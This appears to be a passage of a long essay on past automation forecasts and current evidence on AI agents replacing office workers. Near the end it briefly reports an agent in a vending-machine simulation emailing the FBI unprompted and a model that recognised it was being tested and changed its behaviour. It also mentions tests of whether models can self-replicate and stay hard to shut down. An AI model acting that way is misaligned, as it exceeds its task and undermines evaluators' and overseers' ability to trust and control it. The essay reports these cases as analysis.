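The history of offshoring counts against forecasts that firms will replace their remote staff within a year or two of a capable agent going on sale. For more than twenty years, American firms could hire people abroad who cost a fraction as much, learned on the job and could answer for their mistakes, yet many jobs that could have moved did not. Companies have also been slow to use freelancers. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, Upwork's Hayden Brown told analysts that only about 10% of the roughly $650 billion that large companies spend on temporary and contract labor had historically gone to freelancers. Brown was describing an opportunity for Upwork, but the figure also suggests that companies don't necessarily use cheap remote workers just because they can.

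There are good reasons to expect agents to spread faster than offshoring did. India had to educate each new programmer, and Blinder noted in 2007 that shortages were already raising wages there. An AI company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the computers. A small firm that would never have opened an office in Bangalore can subscribe to an agent for a month and cancel. Working with offshore staff became easier slowly, as networks and video improved, whereas a new model can reduce the time colleagues spend checking and fixing an agent's work within months.

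The reason Ozimek gave for the slow pace may also be weakening. He argued that factory work moved abroad quickly because firms wanted the lowest cost, while in knowledge work they care more about quality. American clients on Upwork hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, which he thought was partly due to a shared language and culture. If Siddiq and Zhang are right that clients in exposed categories now care less about a freelancer's record and more about price, knowledge work is becoming a little more like factory work in this respect.

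The comparison with offshoring can also make agents look better than they are. An offshore clerk needs less supervision each month as they learn the importer's habits, but an agent may continue to need as much as it did at the start. If agents keep failing in ways that take hours to find, they could spread more slowly than offshoring did in jobs where mistakes are expensive, even if the agents are cheap.

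If handing over the work is the main obstacle, agents should progress fastest in work that firms have already offshored. To offshore a task, a firm has to write instructions, separate the task from the rest of the office's work and decide how to check the result. An agent needs much the same preparation. Call centers in Manila and back offices in Bangalore might lose work to agents well before the importer's clerk does.

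## Earlier forecasts of office automation

People have predicted the end of clerical work since American companies began using computers for office data in the mid-1950s. Some experts at the time expected computers to displace huge numbers of clerks. Riche (1982), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that US clerical employment instead grew from about 10 million in 1960, or 15% of all employment, to more than 18 million in 1980, or 19%. Many of those jobs did disappear later, so the early forecasts were not all wrong.

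### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the boldest forecasts. In a 1957 lecture that Simon gave, he and his co-writer Allen Newell claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as people do within a "visible future" (text in Conversable Economist, *1957*, 2020). In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to take over every function in an organization in much less than 25 years. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), he predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

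Simon and Newell had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, using rules of thumb to pick promising steps. Simon thought people solved most problems in much the same way, so he expected better programs to eventually solve them too. By 1985 such programs were useful in a few narrow fields, but none could do a receptionist's job. AGIRecord, a website that collects old AI forecasts, counts the prediction as wrong in its entry *Herbert A. Simon*.

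Simon did not expect mass unemployment, though. He thought the average family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000 and would have plenty of uses for the money. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a review in which the economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at this because he doubted that people's wants could keep growing so fast. Actual family income in 2000 was less than half what Simon had predicted.

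### The paperless office

In June 1975 *Business Week* published an article on the office of the future. George Pake, the head of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, predicted that by 1995 he would use a screen and keyboard on his desk to call up documents and get his mail, as Business Insider's *40 Years Ago, This Is What People Thought* recounts. Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little expected businesses to be using less paper by 1980 and to keep most of their records electronically by 1990. About as many experts in the article, which the blog Afflictor reproduces, thought such an office was still a long way off.

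Pake's description of a 1995 office was very accurate. Giuliano was right that records would become electronic, but Calvert (1987) wrote in *The paperless office* that offices were using more paper than ever. Computers and printers had made documents so cheap to produce that people produced more of them. American offices did not begin to use less paper until around 2000.

People also had good reasons to keep paper. American Heritage describes a manager whom the researchers Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper met at a high-tech laboratory. Stacks of paper covered his office, but he could find any document within seconds. He hid the stacks in a closet whenever the head of the company visited, and his work slowed for a week or two afterwards.

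*The Economist* identified a different obstacle in 1978, in an article reproduced in infostory's *The office of the future is coming in dribs and drabs* (2015). The machines already existed, but computers and fax machines could not yet communicate with each other. Computer use is partly an answer to this problem, since an agent can move information between programs that are not connected.

### Word processors and clerical jobs

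The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief and his colleague Faye Duchin made a much more detailed forecast in a 1984 report, which became a book in 1986. They used a model of how industries buy from one another to estimate how computers would change employment up to 2000. According to the book publisher's summary, they concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by then, but they expected clerks to do badly.

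Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, examined the projections for 1982 to 1995. Leontief and Duchin expected total employment to grow by 34% and clerical employment to fall from 18.0 million to 17.8 million. They projected 7% fewer secretaries, 18% fewer bank tellers and 72% fewer office machine operators.

Much of this came from their assumptions about word processors. They assumed that a word processor would save 80% of the labor of typing and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. If the amount of typing stayed the same, the labor required would fall to

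$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44,$$

or 44% of its old level. Secretaries would lose less, because only 24% of them typed full time and the others spent a fifth of their time on it. Typing therefore took up about 39% of secretaries' time, and the same machines would save about 22% of their labor.

Hunt and Hunt objected that the 80% figure came from a single unsigned article in a trade magazine. The other studies Leontief and Duchin cited found savings of 20% to 50%. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no lasting new work, but Hunt and Hunt expected people to ask for more drafts, form letters and updated reports. Under Leontief and Duchin's assumptions, the amount of typing would have had to grow about 2.3 times to keep every typist employed.

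Growth in demand had outweighed losses of clerical jobs before. Hunt and Hunt calculated that the US gained 4.1 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. About 3 million came from general economic growth and 0.6 million from the growth of industries that employ many clerks. The remaining 0.5 million came from increases in the share of clerks within industries. In finance, probably the heaviest user of office automation, that share fell. The fall alone would have cut clerical jobs there by 7%, but the industry grew so fast that its clerical jobs increased by 37%.

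The government's household survey, which defines clerical work somewhat differently, counted about 16.4 million clerical workers in 1983, 18.4 million in 1995 and 18.7 million in 2000. The number rose about 12% by 1995, whereas Leontief and Duchin had projected a small decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected an increase of 26.5%, which was too high by about as much as their projection was too low.

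Leontief and Duchin's forecasts look better for particular occupations. Hunt and Hunt wrote that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase", but it fell substantially. The table gives approximate US counts from different surveys, so only the large changes are meaningful.

| Occupation | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Typists | Nearly 1 million in 1980 | Fewer than 60,000 in the early 2020s |
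| Secretaries | 3.9 million in 1983 | 2.6 million in 2000 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.8 million in 1980 | 1.6 million in the early 2020s |
| Bank tellers | 600,000 in 2010 | 339,200 in 2025 |

Some of the decline in secretaries is only a change of title, because many employers began to call them administrative assistants, but typing jobs did disappear. The number of typists grew very fast in the 1950s and 1960s, fell by 23% in the 1970s and kept falling as managers got computers and began to type their own letters. The number of bookkeeping clerks held up better, but their share of total employment fell sharply because total employment grew by more than half over the same period.

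Computers also created clerical jobs. Hunt and Hunt found that the number of computer operators rose from 868 in 1950 to more than 400,000 in 1980. Most of those jobs have since disappeared too, as computers have needed less supervision.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

A 1973 *New York Times* article reported that cash machines might replace up to 75% of bank tellers, according to *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*, a post by MX, which sells banking technology. The economist James Bessen later made the outcome famous. His figures, as reported in econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), show that the number of American cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

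Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen's explanation that cash machines made branches cheaper to run by cutting the number of tellers an average city branch needed from about 21 to about 13, so banks opened more branches. To employ as many tellers as before, banks would have needed about 62% more branches. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's other services.

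States and Congress also contributed to these changes by removing restrictions on where banks could open branches. Morisi (1996) found that commercial banks were managing growing assets with fewer employees, and attributed the job losses to bank failures and mergers, and possibly to cash machines. The example shows that banks could still employ tellers after introducing cash machines, but not how many they would have employed without them.

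The increase did not last. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. By 2025 the number had fallen by roughly 40%. In its handbook entry *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further fall to 294,500 by 2035, about the same as in 1970. The Bureau expects this mainly because customers now deposit checks by phone and do other banking online, so banks need fewer branches. It also expects better cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

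The 1973 forecast was therefore wrong for more than thirty years. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run. Tellers' jobs then began to disappear because smartphones gave customers less reason to visit a branch.

### The 47% estimate

The best-known modern estimate comes from Frey and Osborne (2016), whose *The future of employment* first appeared as a working paper in 2013. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two", or by about 2023 to 2033. Like Blinder's figures for offshoring, this was an estimate of what would be technically possible, though many people read it as a forecast of job losses.

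Frey and Osborne argued that computers were no longer limited to routine work, and gave Google's driverless car as an example. Working with machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to how much each occupation required dexterity, creativity and social skill. They used the model to calculate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and classed those above 70% as high risk.

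The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in survey data only about a quarter of those clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. When Arntz and her colleagues estimated risk from individual workers' tasks instead of their occupations, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9%.

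That reply was a good argument against treating an occupation as a single unit. But teamwork and personal contact protect a job from automation only as long as machines are bad at them and employers require them. In 2020, much of that contact moved to video and chat, where an AI agent can at least take part.

The scores have been somewhat useful for predicting which jobs grow. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, which covers 21 countries over about a decade, found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. Total employment grew in every country. ITIF, a think tank that generally favors new technology, reports in *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) that American occupations with higher scores were only slightly more likely to lose jobs. It also ridicules the high scores for fashion models and school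 bus drivers.

Frey and Osborne were also wrong about which skills would not be automated. They gave writers and authors about a 4% probability of automation, yet content writing is one of the kinds of freelance work that AI has affected most. Their later deadline is still seven years away, and today's language models may automate a large share of jobs by then. If so, their estimate of the total could be about right, even though their ranking of occupations was partly wrong.

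### Robotic process automation

Robotic process automation (RPA) is the direct forerunner of computer-use agents. An RPA program, which vendors call a robot, repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes in ordinary office software. At the furniture importer, it could open each invoice from a German supplier, copy the amount into the accounting system and press "save". Vendors sold RPA as a way to automate work without replacing old software that has no API, and developers now sell computer use in much the same way.

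The consulting firm Deloitte projected from a 2017 survey that nearly every company would use RPA within five years if adoption continued at its current pace. Forrester, the research firm that had predicted large-scale offshoring, expected annual spending on RPA software to reach $2.9 billion by 2021. Spending reached about that level in 2022, roughly a year later than forecast. But Deloitte found that just 3% of the companies it surveyed had expanded to 50 or more robots, and many companies never expanded much further.

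One reason was that the scripts broke easily. A script finds a button by its position on the screen or by a label in the program's code. If the software company moves the button or changes its label, the script stops or, worse, types data into the wrong field. Each script therefore needs somebody to maintain it, and a company with hundreds of scripts needs a team.

The other reason was exceptions. A script can process an invoice only if the programmer anticipated everything on it, and a person has to handle any other invoice. Suppose the importer's clerk handles 100 invoices, of which 80 are routine and take three minutes each, while 20 are unusual and take fifteen minutes each. A script that processes every routine invoice handles 80% of the invoices but saves only 44% of her time. The importer still needs the clerk, and also needs someone to maintain the script.

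A general agent should remove most of the first problem, because it can look for the "save" button wherever it is and start on a new program without anyone writing a script. However, even cosmetic changes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent on OSWorld.

An agent can also deal with some exceptions, such as an invoice in Danish or one with the total in an unusual place. It cannot deal with the two missing chairs unless it finds out about the second truck, which isn't mentioned on any screen. An RPA script has the advantage of doing the same thing every time, so a company can test it once and trust it until something changes, whereas an agent may process the same invoice correctly one day and wrongly the next.

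### How much the old forecasts count

The forecasters made different kinds of mistakes, and the table gives the main one for each.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines able to do any human work | 1985 | None came close | The technology |
| Giuliano: offices use less paper | 1980 | Use rose until about 2000 | Demand |
| Press report: up to 75% fewer tellers | Unclear | More tellers until about 2010, then a steep fall | Demand and timing |
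| Leontief and Duchin: slightly fewer clerks | 1995 | About 12% more | Demand |
| Frey and Osborne: 47% of jobs at high risk | 2023 to 2033 | Slower growth in high-risk jobs so far | The tasks in each job |
| Deloitte: nearly universal use of RPA | About 2022 | Wide use, but mostly on a small scale | The tasks in each job |

Simon's mistake should count for very little against a forecast about AI agents. He was guessing about programs that did not exist, whereas anyone can now test an agent by giving it a task. A program that proved theorems in the 1950s is almost no evidence of what a language model will be able to do in 2028.

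Earlier mistakes about demand and about the tasks in a job should be more relevant to current forecasts than mistakes about technology, because customers and employers change less than technology does. A forecaster who expects accountants to lose their jobs once agents can prepare accounts is making the same assumption as the people who expected cash machines to replace tellers.

But most of these examples involve machines that did only part of a job. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Bessen found that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one, that of elevator operator. He also pointed out that the number of weavers grew in the 19th century even though machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, because cheaper cloth sold so much better. Both examples depend on people still doing the remaining work. When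 a machine does the whole job, Bessen wrote, employment in that job has to fall. A true drop-in worker would do the whole job, so these examples apply to agents only as long as they can't.

The record of past forecasts is also biased, because people like to quote failed predictions but rarely list the experts who correctly expected telephone operators or typists to disappear. Several of the failed predictions were just too early. About forty years passed between the first American cash machine, in 1969, and the lasting decline in bank tellers. Delays like this are a good reason to forecast job losses later, but they give little reason to doubt that the losses will happen.

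Bank tellers illustrate the risk of relying too much on the record. In 2019 Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* cited them as a reassuring example and noted that there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, although the number of tellers was already well below its peak. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, was still comparing AI to the cash machine in August 2026, the same month the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its projection of 13% fewer tellers by 2035.

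## Replacing a worker or reorganizing the work

The furniture importer could stop using invoices instead of having a clerk or an agent track down the two missing chairs. The warehouse would scan in the chairs that arrive, and software would pay the supplier the agreed price for each one. It would pay for 38 chairs one day and two the next, and nobody in the office would need to know about the second truck.

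Ford made this change in the 1980s. The consultant Michael Hammer reported in 1990 that Ford's North American accounts payable department had employed more than 500 people. Ford had expected to cut about a fifth of those jobs by computerizing its existing procedures, but it cut 75% by eliminating invoices. Hammer made his living from such redesigns, and he later guessed that at least half of the companies that tried one did not get the results they wanted. Ford could also tell its suppliers what to do, which a small importer cannot.

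People who forecast a drop-in remote worker, such as Aschenbrenner, expect agents to spread fast because a firm can put one into an existing job without changing anything else. Others expect most of the gains to come from changes like Ford's, in which firms rearrange work around what the machine does well. They think this will take years because every firm has to work out its own arrangement.

### How factories adopted electricity

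Those who expect slower change usually cite the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David (1990). In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to supply half. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

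A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When owners bought electric motors, they often kept the shafts and had each motor turn one section of them. This "group drive" was close to a drop-in replacement for the steam engine. The alternative, "unit drive", gave each machine its own motor. This mattered a great deal because, as David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, a factory without shafts to hold up could be a light building on one floor, with the machines placed in the order the work passed through them. The owner could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

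For about three decades, manufacturing output relative to the labor and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Redesign was only part of the reason. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise real industrial wages to 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier. Higher wages gave owners a strong reason to use labor more efficiently. David and Wright attribute the long delay before the 1920s mostly to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth replacing. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, reports large gains for the factories that adopted electricity and cites finance and infrastructure as obstacles for many that did not.

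Most of these obstacles are smaller for agents. The importer needs no loan or power line to subscribe to one, and it has no building to tear down. But its procedures, job descriptions and old software still work, and they could delay a redesign as the old factories did. The length of the delay in electrification is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to redesign work around agents. The order of events may be a better guide. Factory owners made the easy substitution first and got the larger gains later, from factories laid out for the new motors.

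The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between better AI methods, products built with them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades because it depends on how fast people and organizations change. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Someone who expects fast adoption could reply that a capable agent would help with the reorganization by writing the new procedures and moving the old records, which electric motors could not do. That would speed up the paperwork, but a firm's managers would still have to agree on who loses which responsibilities.

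Reorganizing work also makes it harder to tell from official statistics whether AI is raising productivity. Suppose the importer's manager spends two months cleaning up supplier records and writing down rules so that an agent can use them. The statistics count her salary as a cost but mostly don't count the records and rules as output, so the firm looks less productive than it is. Later, when the firm benefits from this investment that the statistics mostly left out, its productivity seems to grow faster than it really does.

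Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimated the size of this effect for computer hardware and software. With the hidden investments counted, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak productivity figures, but it doesn't help much in judging whether AI works, since useless software and useful software that firms are still learning to use could both produce weak figures for a while.

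### When the last tasks become more valuable

In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes the conditions under which something like this could happen. It builds on a 1993 model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the O-ring, the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's model calculates the quality of the whole by multiplying together the quality of every step, so one bad step can ruin the rest.

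Gans and Goldfarb add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some of her tasks, she can spend longer on the others and do them better. This improvement is also worth more because it multiplies the value of the machine's work.

Suppose a job has five steps, and a perfect week's work is worth $4,000. If $q_i$ is the quality of step $i$, between 0 and 1, the work is worth

$$\$4{,}000 \times q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5.$$

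A clerk spends eight hours a week on each of five steps. Her quality on a step after $h$ hours is $1 - 0.8/h$, or 0.90 for eight hours. Her week's work is worth $4,000 multiplied by the quality of each step, which is $4,000 × 0.9⁵, or about $2,360. An agent then takes over four steps at a quality of 0.98. If she spends all 40 hours on the last step, she also reaches 0.98, and the week's work is worth about $3,620. Her improvement from 0.90 to 0.98 on that step accounts for $295 of the weekly value, whereas the same improvement would have added only $210 without the agent.

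So far this supports Amodei's remark. But the firm can also save on wages, and the result changes if it employs five such clerks at $1,200 a week each. Each week it has five clerks' worth of work, and it can divide the last step among any number of them. The table shows the value of the work minus the clerks' pay. It leaves out the cost of the agent, which is the same in every row.

| Clerks kept | Quality of the last step | Left after pay, if a perfect week is worth $4,000 | Left after pay, if it is worth $20,000 |
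|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | $15,400 | $81,800 |
| 2 | 0.95 | $15,100 | $85,200 |
| 3 | 0.967 | $14,200 | $85,600 |
| 4 | 0.975 | $13,200 | $85,100 |
| 5 | 0.98 | $12,100 | $84,400 |

In the first case, the firm does best with one clerk. The job still exists with a fifth of its tasks, but four of the five people who did it are out of work unless the firm finds about five times as much work. When mistakes cost more, as they might in a law firm, the firm does best with three clerks. Where mistakes cost less, the one remaining clerk could also lose her job. She does her step at a quality of 0.90, but an agent that did it at 0.84 would leave the firm with slightly more money, before the agent's own cost, because the firm would save her pay.

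Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its automatable tasks, overstate how many people will be displaced when the tasks depend on each other like this. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return on automating the next. Adoption could then come in jumps even if agents improve smoothly. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's idea of a sudden rise in value, although in Gans and Goldfarb's model the jump comes from the structure of the job.

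In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects the remaining tasks to become more valuable mainly in professional services, medicine and management, where human judgment can limit the quality of the result. He thinks AI may displace people more directly in clerical work. Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. If AI reads a hospital's scans, for example, the hospital might have its radiologists both consult with physicians and oversee the AI, or it might give these duties to different people. A forecast based on today's job titles would miss both outcomes.

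### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of one firm, a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

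The company reached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their main estimate, and some of their other methods give smaller estimates. Developers improved by only about 12% when they first adopted AI and gained the rest as they used it more. The changes also got larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into more pull requests to reach the target.

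Much of this fits the view that gains depend on reorganization. AI raised output by about 44% in newer codebases but by only 12% in those from before 2022, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology. But reaching the target took ten months, much less than the decades electrification took. He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case, because it put no limit on AI spending and was already enthusiastic about AI.

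The biggest reorganization was in code review. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI, by the company's own label | Near 0 | About 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
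| Reviewed by an automated reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, people who no longer have to write code would spend the time on the remaining steps, such as review, but developers at this company did not. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without comment. The developers seem to have used their extra capacity to produce more code, which the target rewarded.

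The company did not reverse changes more often as a result, so quality did not fall suddenly, but reversals would not reveal code that will be hard to maintain in three years. Other evidence on review is mixed. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes needed about as many rounds of review as others, though review took about 20% longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

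All this happened without the company giving a developer's job to an agent. The developers used AI as a tool, and monthly spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. That is still small compared with a developer's salary, so a company could spend many times as much before it could justify the cost only by hiring fewer people.

### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, came closer to replacing workers directly. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Many of these agents worked for outside contractors, so Klarna could reduce their number without dismissing its own staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered.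 Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna kept the assistant, though critics of AI often describe this as a failure. By late 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people. The figures are Klarna's own, and it had reason to look efficient because it was preparing to go public for much of this time.

The case partly supports each view. Within weeks, the assistant took over a large amount of work in a department that Klarna had already separated from the rest of the company and largely outsourced. But it did not take over whole jobs. The work ended up divided differently, with software answering the routine questions and fewer people handling the rest.

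### Job postings and young workers

If agents were filling jobs, firms that benefit from agents should be advertising fewer openings. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed American companies. Few firms publish how much they use agents, so the paper infers each firm's exposure from its share price. It measures agent use with weekly data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 AI models, by counting the tokens in responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool. A firm has high exposure if its shares tend to do well relative to the market in weeks when this use grows fast.

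In one study, firms one standard deviation more exposed to AI agents than average, which would put them ahead of roughly five firms in six, had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. Before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025, firms with different exposure had shown no clear difference in posting growth. In the six months after the release, the same difference in exposure was associated with 4.73% lower growth. Exposure to AI use in general showed no such association once the study accounted for exposure to agents.

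The slowdown was concentrated in postings for jobs below senior level, where growth was 4.54% lower. Senior postings showed no clear change. Postings for jobs where applicants were expected to use AI tools also showed little change, and advertised pay did not fall.

This is some of the best evidence so far that agents affect hiring across the economy, but the measure of exposure may be unreliable. It is based on 26 weeks of share prices, and on average it is highest for makers of consumer durables, which is odd if it measures how much office work agents can do. In autumn 2025, the best agents could also complete very few of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so they are unlikely to have been filling many vacancies. Firms may instead have hired less because they expected better agents soon, or because their existing programmers were getting more done.

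Firms seem to have adjusted within months, which fits the replacement view. But they kept hiring senior people while taking on fewer juniors, which changes how their teams work and so fits the reorganization view. Borri and colleagues also found that the standard measures of occupations' exposure to AI predicted little about changes in a firm's job postings, which is consistent with Gans and Goldfarb's warning about adding up tasks.

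Payroll records show a similar pattern by age. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found weaker employment growth among young workers in exposed occupations, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A firm that replaces people with drop-in workers would presumably dismiss some of its existing staff, so a 19% gap that comes mostly from reduced hiring is weaker evidence of replacement than it first appears.

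Other research suggests smaller effects on employment. In a 2026 study that Borri and colleagues summarize, Hampole and co-authors found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that firms offset much of the job loss by moving people to other tasks and growing. This is what one would expect if firms reorganize work. The finding offers less reassurance about a future agent that could also do the tasks people move to.

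### AI coworkers as products

AI companies now advertise agents in terms normally used for employees. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage what it calls AI coworkers. OpenAI promised these agents onboarding, feedback and clear permissions, like those a new hire gets. But it also offered to send its own engineers to help customers' teams get the agents running. A customer that needs this help is buying something closer to a new business system than a temporary worker.

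Anthropic's Cowork, released in January 2026, is more clearly a tool. A person gives Claude access to files on her computer and asks it to do a piece of work. Plugins that Anthropic added later that month supply instructions and connections for fields such as law, sales or finance. Borri and colleagues cite a study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that stocks of companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse around the launch of these plugins. Investors seem to have worried about firms that sell digital products, but their reaction is little evidence of whether customers would use the plugins to fill jobs.

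OpenRouter's data give a rough idea of what people use agents for. Responses that ended in a tool call made up 76.8% of its tokens by September 2026, up from 8.5% a year earlier. In a sample of requests from June to October, coding accounted for about a third of the tokens, and multi-step planning and running workflows for another third. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its data do not show how many of those workflows used to be somebody's job. Most of the examples that vendors publish are also workflows, such as Anthropic's insurance-claims agent. Each is a single process that a firm has chosen and prepared, with people responsible for everything around it.

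Firms are also hiring people to do that preparation. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) studied companies that had started recruiting staff to integrate generative AI into their work. Junior employment at these companies fell relative to other companies. If agents could take over a junior employee's job on their own, the companies would have needed the integrators much less.

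## Agents that earn, buy and contract on their own account

An agent could also do business for itself instead of working for a firm. No firm would have to reorganize to make use of it, so that slow process would not hold it back. For this reason, people who study AI risks treat general computer use as a threshold for independent economic action as well as for office work. A program that trades through an API normally needs an account from the company that runs the market, and the company can refuse. But nearly every market also has a website where people compare prices, place orders and advertise what they are selling. An agent that can use such a site as a person does needs no special permission to trade.

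Companies can still object. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, alleging that the agent posed as an ordinary browser. Amazon would have had more trouble if it could not identify the agent's owner.

### What an independent agent needs

An agent that lived on its own earnings would need five things, and greater skill would provide only some of them.

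| Requirement | Main obstacle | How an agent might meet it today |
|---|---|---|
| A legal identity | Law | A person or company owns the business |
| A means of payment | Identity checks | The owner's bank account, or a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Something to sell | Skill | Software, reports or other digital goods |
| Customers | Mostly skill | Advertising and email, though many marketplaces check who their sellers are |
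| Computing power | Money | Sales that exceed the cost of running the model |

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and an agent is not a legal person, so it can't open an account in its own name however capable it is. It can use a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires only a secret key. But most landlords and suppliers want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually check identity too. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let someone set up a company, put software in control of it and then leave it without any human members, but this idea is largely untested.

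An agent also depends on whoever runs its model. Anthropic or OpenAI can cut off an agent that uses its models by closing the account, but an agent built on a downloadable model needs only a rented server. AI developers and government institutes test whether models could copy themselves to other computers and pay for their own upkeep, because an agent that could do both would be hard to shut down.

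A human owner removes the legal obstacles and becomes responsible for what the agent does. All the experiments with real businesses described below had an owner, so they test an agent's skill rather than its independence.

### Simulated vending machines

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents businesses to run. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested agents on managing a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock and setting prices are simple tasks, but one run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. According to a French news report, *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Sonnet emailed the FBI in one of these runs to report a financial cybercrime.

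In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible in one simulated year. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

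Newer models have not always done better. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on the benchmark, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognized that it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark from its paper. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. The same model reportedly did best on the Remote Labor Index, so its low rank may reflect its suspicion more than its ability to run a business. It would presumably not have mistaken a real supplier's bankruptcy for part of a test, though an agent that suspects everyone could do badly in real trade too.

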